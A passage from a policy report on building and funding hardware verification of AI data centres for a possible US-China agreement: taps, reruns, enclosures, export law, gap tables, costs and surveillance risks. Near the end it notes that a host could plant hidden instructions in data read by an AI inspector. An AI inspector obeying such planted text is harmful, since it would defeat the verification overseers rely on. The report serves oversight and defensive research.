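FlexHEG would probably face stronger objections, because its periodic licences could stop a chip from working. If the aim is an agreement with China, developers should make the first prototypes report only, with no remote shutdown. They should also avoid promoting the same device as a tool for American export controls.

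### Chinese participation so far

The closest thing to joint work on AI verification is a policy paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It explores how far the two countries could cooperate. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, who study international relations in Shanghai and Beijing, and Jeffrey Ding, an American specialist in Chinese technology.

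They discuss how to turn policy goals into claims that someone can check, then describe three complementary approaches to verification. Oversight-based verification roughly corresponds to inspections and audits, proof-based verification to cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification to equipment in chips or data centres.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. They conclude that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing, and that public authorities and industry will have to be involved. A hardware programme would therefore need to contact Chinese officials and data-centre operators before the design is final.

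Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote the new paper, had also worked on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The new paper therefore adds Chinese scholars to an existing network. It does not show that a Chinese laboratory is building equipment, though Chinese universities do have specialists with the right skills.

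Some Chinese scholars also want joint design. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University writes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Dong argues that Beijing cannot separate tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that unverifiable Chinese pledges do little to reassure Washington. Dong wants scientists to build the verification technology now, without waiting for political trust. A foreign team could contact Dong, though one scholar's article is not government policy. The team could prepare by reading *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022), which reviews mainstream Chinese thinking and practice.

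The US and Chinese governments are holding talks, mostly about AI emergencies, that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. In September, the two countries agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). IFP wants the US government to use the talks to prepare verification measures as well. Finding the right counterpart may be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate AI risks.

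### What the law lets partners share

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen visiting an American laboratory can legally count as exporting it to China. Information that anyone can freely read is generally exempt, although some encryption code has extra requirements. Publishing a gateway's design can therefore be legally simpler than emailing an unpublished draft to one Chinese engineer. Sending an advanced AI server to China for a test may still need a licence, even if the tap's design is public.

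These controls have already stopped one joint verification project. Van der Vink and Paine describe how the United States proposed in 1979 to put an American seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the United States had tightened technology controls in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment. A programme should therefore obtain its licences before it makes an offer.

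Classification is a risk mainly for government work. In general, the US government can classify information that it produces, owns or controls, which could include test results from a national laboratory or an intelligence agency. A foreign partner would then lose access to those results. The government can also withhold information that the other side is willing to release, as it did when it refused to publish the power of several Soviet explosions even after the Soviet Union had given permission.

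Grant conditions can exclude a partner before any of these laws apply, as the flexHEG round did with Chinese companies. A funder that wants Chinese participation should check four conditions:

- whether a Chinese institution can receive money or must pay its own costs
- whether Chinese engineers can read unpublished designs
- who must approve a publication, and how quickly
- whether the funder can later restrict access to work that has already begun

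The Chinese partner would need its own legal advice. The regulator that summoned Nvidia relied on China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws, and a foreign monitoring device in a Chinese data centre would probably raise questions under the same laws.

### Open designs, separate factories and private tests

Rival states can combine the three choices. They would publish one joint design, and each would make its own copy and have its own agencies attack it in private. Aarne and Petrie describe a version of flexHEG for two blocs that distrust each other. All data would pass through two security processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would achieve little without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device if they believed the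 blocs would not collude.

They suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. It also creates a new danger, because either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An alarm followed by an investigation would be safer for a first agreement.

The right treatment depends on how well experts can check a component after someone else has designed it:

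| Component | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and rerun software | Publish, and let each side build it from the source code | Experts can read it and prove some of its properties |
| Security processor | Adapt an open design, with a separate factory for each side | Each processor checks the other |
| Enclosure | Design jointly from the start | Nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier is secure |
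| Power sensors and optical splitters | Publish the specification, and let each side supply its own | They are simple, and both sides can compare the readings |
| AI chip | Leave it out of the shared work | A tap does not need its design, and sharing it could break export rules |
| Keys, and each side's best attacks | Keep them secret | A new key or a repair can restore security without revealing them |

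Aarne and Petrie offer two alternatives to a single joint design for the enclosure. The blocs could put one enclosure inside another, or each could make the enclosures for the other's chips. The second arrangement would give each bloc a strong reason to make its enclosures hard for the other to open. Aarne and Petrie would not use this arrangement for the security processor, because a hidden flaw could let the maker restrict the other side's chips.

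An agency that tests privately could still hide a flaw. The partners could require both agencies to report flaws by the same date, but neither agency could prove that its list was complete. Each side would depend less on the other's tests if it dismantled some randomly chosen copies of the device from the other's stock, as inspectors could with warhead detectors.

A small programme could try most of this with the gateway. At the earlier estimate of $400,000 in salaries for one device, two teams working separately would cost about $800,000. An American or British team and a Chinese one could agree on a specification, build their own versions from commercial parts, and feed both versions the same traffic from a public AI model. If the hashes differed, the teams would have to find out why, but could do so without putting any secrets at risk. Each team could then take the other's gateway home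 and try to break it.

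## Finding the work that nobody funds

Even a gateway that survived both teams' attacks would be only one part of a verification system. Other parts have no known funder, and grant calls can easily miss those that are procedures or people. To find them, a funder can start with one claim and follow the evidence from the chip to the verdict:

1. Write down the claim, such as "this rack ran only the approved model".
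2. List every device, program, person and procedure that has to work before the verifier can believe it. Include dull items, such as a tap's power supply.
3. For each item, record who is working on it or paying for it, the best prototype, and who outside the team has attacked it. Date each entry.
4. Where a search finds nothing, write "none known" and ask the groups closest to the problem.

Asking matters because some money is private. Longview Philanthropy, for example, may already be paying for enclosures or red-teaming through its 2025 call.

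Applied to Cankaya's retrofit and the work that supports it, the procedure gives this picture for early December 2026:

| Component | Known builder or backer | Best prototype | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap that hashes traffic | Amodo | Keeps up with a 400-gigabit link if packets are large | None known |
| Gateway that cleans packet headers | None known | Software simulation, and a switch at Rice University | None known |
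| Reruns of inference | Amodo | Working software, with a pilot under construction | Not started |
| Reruns of training | One postdoctoral project, on theory | Repeatable training on eight chips | None known |
| Secure facility for the reruns | None known | Paper design | None known |
| Reports and alarms | Lucid | Planned | Planned |
| Proof that taps are on the right cables | Lucid, for two servers | Planned | Planned |
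| Power sensors | Amodo and Lucid | Working, on one chip at a time | Builders' own tests |
| Memory wiping | Amodo | First test | None known |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | TamperSec and Worcester Polytechnic Institute | No public test figures | None known |
| Radio and power-line blocking | None known | None that a factory could mass-produce | None known |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Anthropic | FlashProve | None known |
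| Inspectors, human or AI | None known | One AI demonstration | None known |
| Search for undeclared data centres | Possibly intelligence agencies | Unknown | Unknown |

A short entry may not show how much work remains. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a server with a 32-core processor could hash every packet arriving on a 400-gigabit link. Two methods, AES-GMAC and SipHash, kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. No method it tested kept up with packets of 512 bytes or smaller, the sizes typical of streamed chatbot replies.

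Both fast methods also use a secret key. In the gateway design, the host recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else leaves the building, so it would need the key too. But these methods are not designed to stop someone with the key from finding different data with the same hash, which would let a host swap its records afterwards. BLAKE3 needs no key, but it kept up only when the packets were 9,000 bytes. Keeping up would be easier on a slower link, which is a good reason to build the first gateway for 100 gigabits per second.

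### Amodo's progress grades

According to Amodo's status report, the algorithms for recomputation are well ahead of the work needed to deploy them. Besides the three areas mentioned earlier (server security, proof of tap installation, and physical security and audits), the report grades verification reporting as "not on track", according to Lucid Computing.

Server security may be the most serious of these. Cankaya would accept a few kilobits per second of hidden traffic from the host's own AI servers, but the rerun facility needs a much stricter limit because its programmable machines, which the verifier controls, handle the host's weights and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could matter. Nobody has settled how to power the facility safely or how to feed data into it.

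Amodo and Lucid both hope to be paid to close these gaps, so they have an interest in calling them urgent. Cankaya lists several of the same problems as open, including how to install taps securely and what alarm channel could withstand a state. This partly supports their account, though Cankaya and Amodo build on each other's work.

The grades also reflect whether one researcher can do the work alone, which has little to do with anyone's interests. One researcher with a rented chip can improve a rerun algorithm, but testing an installation or an audit takes a building, guards and two groups willing to treat each other as untrustworthy.

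### What has changed since early 2025

Baker and colleagues listed 11 technical and infrastructure problems, along with three general needs (funding, pilots and red teams). They found that most of the problems were receiving little or no work as of early 2025. This was to be expected, since they chose the problems partly because so few people were working on them, but the list is still a useful baseline.

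Four of the 11 items have clearly progressed: analysing tapped traffic, building taps, building sensors, and modelling how much power a given job should use. Progress on the first is partial because Baker and colleagues wanted to analyse the data that chips exchange with one another, while most recent work checks the text that enters and leaves a group of chips. Amodo has also begun something like a fifth item, a small cluster for checking results, but no rival helps to guard it. Work on enclosures has received grants, but no test figures are public.

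The other five show little visible change. One is detecting code or data that a host designed to fool a partial rerun. The remaining four concern the inside of the AI chip. They include checking that a scan of a finished chip matches its design file and persuading manufacturers to adopt open security designs. This agrees with Ansari, who counted on-chip metering and proofs of training among the least mature of the mechanisms a treaty most needs.

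Lists of research gaps can go out of date within months. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's coil experiment now provides one for a single chip.

### Gaps that the recomputation grades leave out

One example of a claim Amodo hopes to support is that training follows agreed code and data, but its pilot uses DiFR, which checks inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have made training repeatable on eight chips with a small loss of speed, so a test of the whole process looks feasible, though nobody appears to be building one. In such a test, the host would train a small model behind a tap, and a second team would rerun steps it had chosen at random.

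To find undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images, suppliers' records, and inspections during construction to look for hidden rooms. They put more weight on people who might talk. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and a data centre's builders and suppliers would add to those numbers. A secret project needs fewer people as AI does more of the research, so this source of evidence is shrinking. IFP would leave the search to intelligence agencies.

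Testing chips from outside the United States is an easier gap to fill. The main published tests of reruns, power sensors and attestation all used Nvidia hardware. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chips such as Huawei's, which may round numbers differently and draw power in different patterns. A laboratory could repeat the power and rerun tests on one Chinese server in a few months. Ideally it would work with a Chinese partner, who could buy the server more easily and would learn the method.

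Standards cost little to write, but getting people to agree on them is hard. Someone has to decide, for example, how many packets go into each hash. Lucid plans to publish formats for declaring jobs and recording check results, which other teams could adopt or criticise.

Inspectors have had almost no attention. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990, and suggests doing the same in British data centres. Software might do some of the work. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that reads a machine's power and temperature records and judges whether it was training a model. Unlike a human inspector, an AI inspector can have its memory wiped afterwards. But a host could hide instructions in the data the AI inspector reads, and nobody has shown that it can reliably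 ignore them.

Scale may be the hardest gap. Lucid's testbed has 16 chips, with a control module in each eight-chip server. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 12,500 modules. If installers made a mistake with one in a thousand, about a dozen servers would be faulty, and the verifier would have to work out whether each fault was accidental. A trial with a few hundred chips would reveal many of these problems for much less money than a full-scale one.

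### Published costs, and what donors have spent

| Item | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All technical work so far on verification for international agreements | Under £15M (about $20M), perhaps £5M to £10M | Milton |
| Full-time engineers worldwide | About 15 | Milton |
| Everyone working on technical verification | Barely 50 | IFP |
| A programme that would put Britain in the lead | £10M (about $13M) | Milton |
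| A mature flexHEG prototype | About $30M over three years | Ammann and Dalrymple |
| An ideal cluster for testing prototypes | Tens of millions of dollars | IFP |
| On-chip metering | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |

Milton runs Amodo and admits to "talking our own book", so the estimates of how little others have done deserve some caution, but they fit the other evidence. Grants to named hardware projects total about $5 million, or $7 million to $15 million with Longview's call, and Milton's figures convert to between $6.5 million and $19.5 million. The headcounts are also compatible, because IFP's 50 can include policy researchers and people who work on verification part-time. Fifteen engineers at $200,000 each would cost $3 million a year.

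Total spending so far is probably less than the $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple think one good prototype would need. Based on Ansari's figures, if someone began developing on-chip metering in January 2027, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

None of these estimates covers an individual gap, such as proving that a tap is on the right cable, so a funder would have to ask several teams for quotes.

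### When an empty row deserves money

Unfunded work may be held up by something other than money. A useful test is to ask a capable team what it would do with a grant in the next six months. If the team would first have to wait for someone else's permission, the grant is premature.

Vendor access is the obstacle for most work inside the chip, since no charity can add a circuit to Nvidia's next product. Access also limits retrofits, and IFP considers access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck. Offers of computing time do not solve this, because verification teams need machines that they own and may damage. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that the support would come as access through Nvidia's cloud partners, with nothing yet agreed. A cloud customer can run software on a server but usually cannot clip a sensor to its power cable.

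A shortage of people is harder to fix with a grant. If a new project hires three of Amodo's engineers, it weakens Amodo. But new projects may be able to hire from other industries, where people already have the skills the work needs. Cankaya lists data-centre networking, high-frequency trading hardware and cryptography among these skills, and thinks one person with the right skills can make a difference in so small a field. A funder can cheaply test whether such people would apply by advertising the jobs before committing the rest of the money.

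Some gaps need an institution to fill them. Milton suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute could review Amodo's pilot and try to disguise training as inference itself, without funding an outside group. In the United States, IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year for its existing tasks but has $15 million, so CAISI may struggle to lead a new consortium.

The most serious doubt is whether there is political demand for this hardware. Participants at Cankaya's Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether finished equipment would change leaders' minds. Supporters argued that fear of a rival's cheating is a main reason for racing, and that verification addresses that fear. Sceptics replied that governments now see more to gain from speed than from restraint, and that better equipment would not change this. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll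 in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This gives the supporters only modest help, because people who want slower development don't necessarily want inspections.

The better argument for early funding is that the equipment takes years to develop, while a crisis could create demand in weeks. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres, because the tools are not ready. The data centres could reopen for permitted uses once the tools worked. So even a small chance of an agreement could justify spending a few million dollars now, though it would not justify equipping every data centre in advance.

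The commercial security market will supply some of the unfunded hardware. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt, and phone companies use network taps for legal wiretaps. A funder can therefore buy an ordinary tap and pay to develop only the extra features a treaty needs, such as a second set of hashes that the rival controls.

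### The risk of surveillance and misuse

Equipment that lets foreign inspectors check an AI company could also help a government watch the company's users. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. IFP also wants to avoid creating a regulatory system prone to misuse.

The danger is greatest where the equipment examines what people wrote. Cankaya wants the screening software to be easy to change as the rules change, and one example rule forbids covert influence campaigns. A government that gained control of the facility could change the software to look for its critics. Cankaya points out that verification could also expose a government that uses AI to identify protesters, but only if the inspectors are independent of that government.

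Baker and colleagues propose safeguards such as monitoring only very large uses of computing (thousands of chips for several months) and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also left lie-detection technology off their list of research problems because it is so easy to abuse. The size limit protects small companies and university laboratories but not the public, whose chatbot conversations run in the large data centres that a treaty would cover.

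Less detailed checks would reduce the risk. In the comments on *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, one reader argued that a near-term defence only has to raise a warning, and would rely mainly on coarse classification of workloads. Power readings can support that without revealing anyone's words. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to fund software that judges the content of conversations, but it barely applies to funding better ways to install a tap. Where a project does need to read content, the grant could require that the screening code be public and that both sides sign every change.

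### How a funder might spend $5 million

The following example assumes that:

- the goal is a retrofit on one or two servers that an outside team has attacked by mid-2028, with a first test of training reruns
- an engineer costs $200,000 a year with overheads, and an AI server costs $300,000
- Amodo and Lucid continue with the money they already have
- no chip manufacturer helps, and no treaty arrives in the meantime

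| Work | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Secure rerun facility | $1.8M | Four engineers for 18 months, and two AI servers |
| Training reruns | $0.8M | Two engineers for 18 months, and rented chips |
| Tap installation and mock audits | $0.7M | Two people for 18 months, and travel |
| Gateway | $0.4M | Four engineers for six months |
| Independent red team | $1.0M | Five person-years of attacks |
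| Reserve | $0.3M | Repairs and repeat tests |

The rerun facility gets the most money because every claim that relies on recomputation depends on it and no one is known to be paying for it. Two servers are enough for the host's and verifier's machines to check each other, though a treaty version would add a third party's machine. The budget leaves out work inside the chip, where a vendor's consent matters more than $5 million, and proofs of inference, which companies already fund. It also leaves out enclosures until Longview says whether it has paid for any.

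The four building projects would take 14 person-years, with about nine engineers working at a time. Nine is more than half of Milton's figure of 15, so the plan works only if most of the recruits come from outside the field. If the advertisements attract nobody suitable within six months, the funder should shrink the programme instead of hiring from Amodo and Lucid.

The funder should release the money in stages. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilots first, then bringing in the best attackers, and then asking manufacturers to adopt the design, because skilled testers and manufacturers have little time to spare. The funder could spend perhaps $50,000 of the red-team money on criticism of the plans and hold the rest until there is a working system to attack.

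Different assumptions would change the budget. If the AI Security Institute agreed to attack the pilot at its own expense, much of the $1 million could go to enclosures or to tests on Chinese chips. A funder who expected governments to regulate only how people use finished models could drop the training reruns. A funder who expected an agreement within a year should put most of the money into training inspectors and rehearsing how to confirm that chips are switched off, because none of the new equipment would be ready in time.
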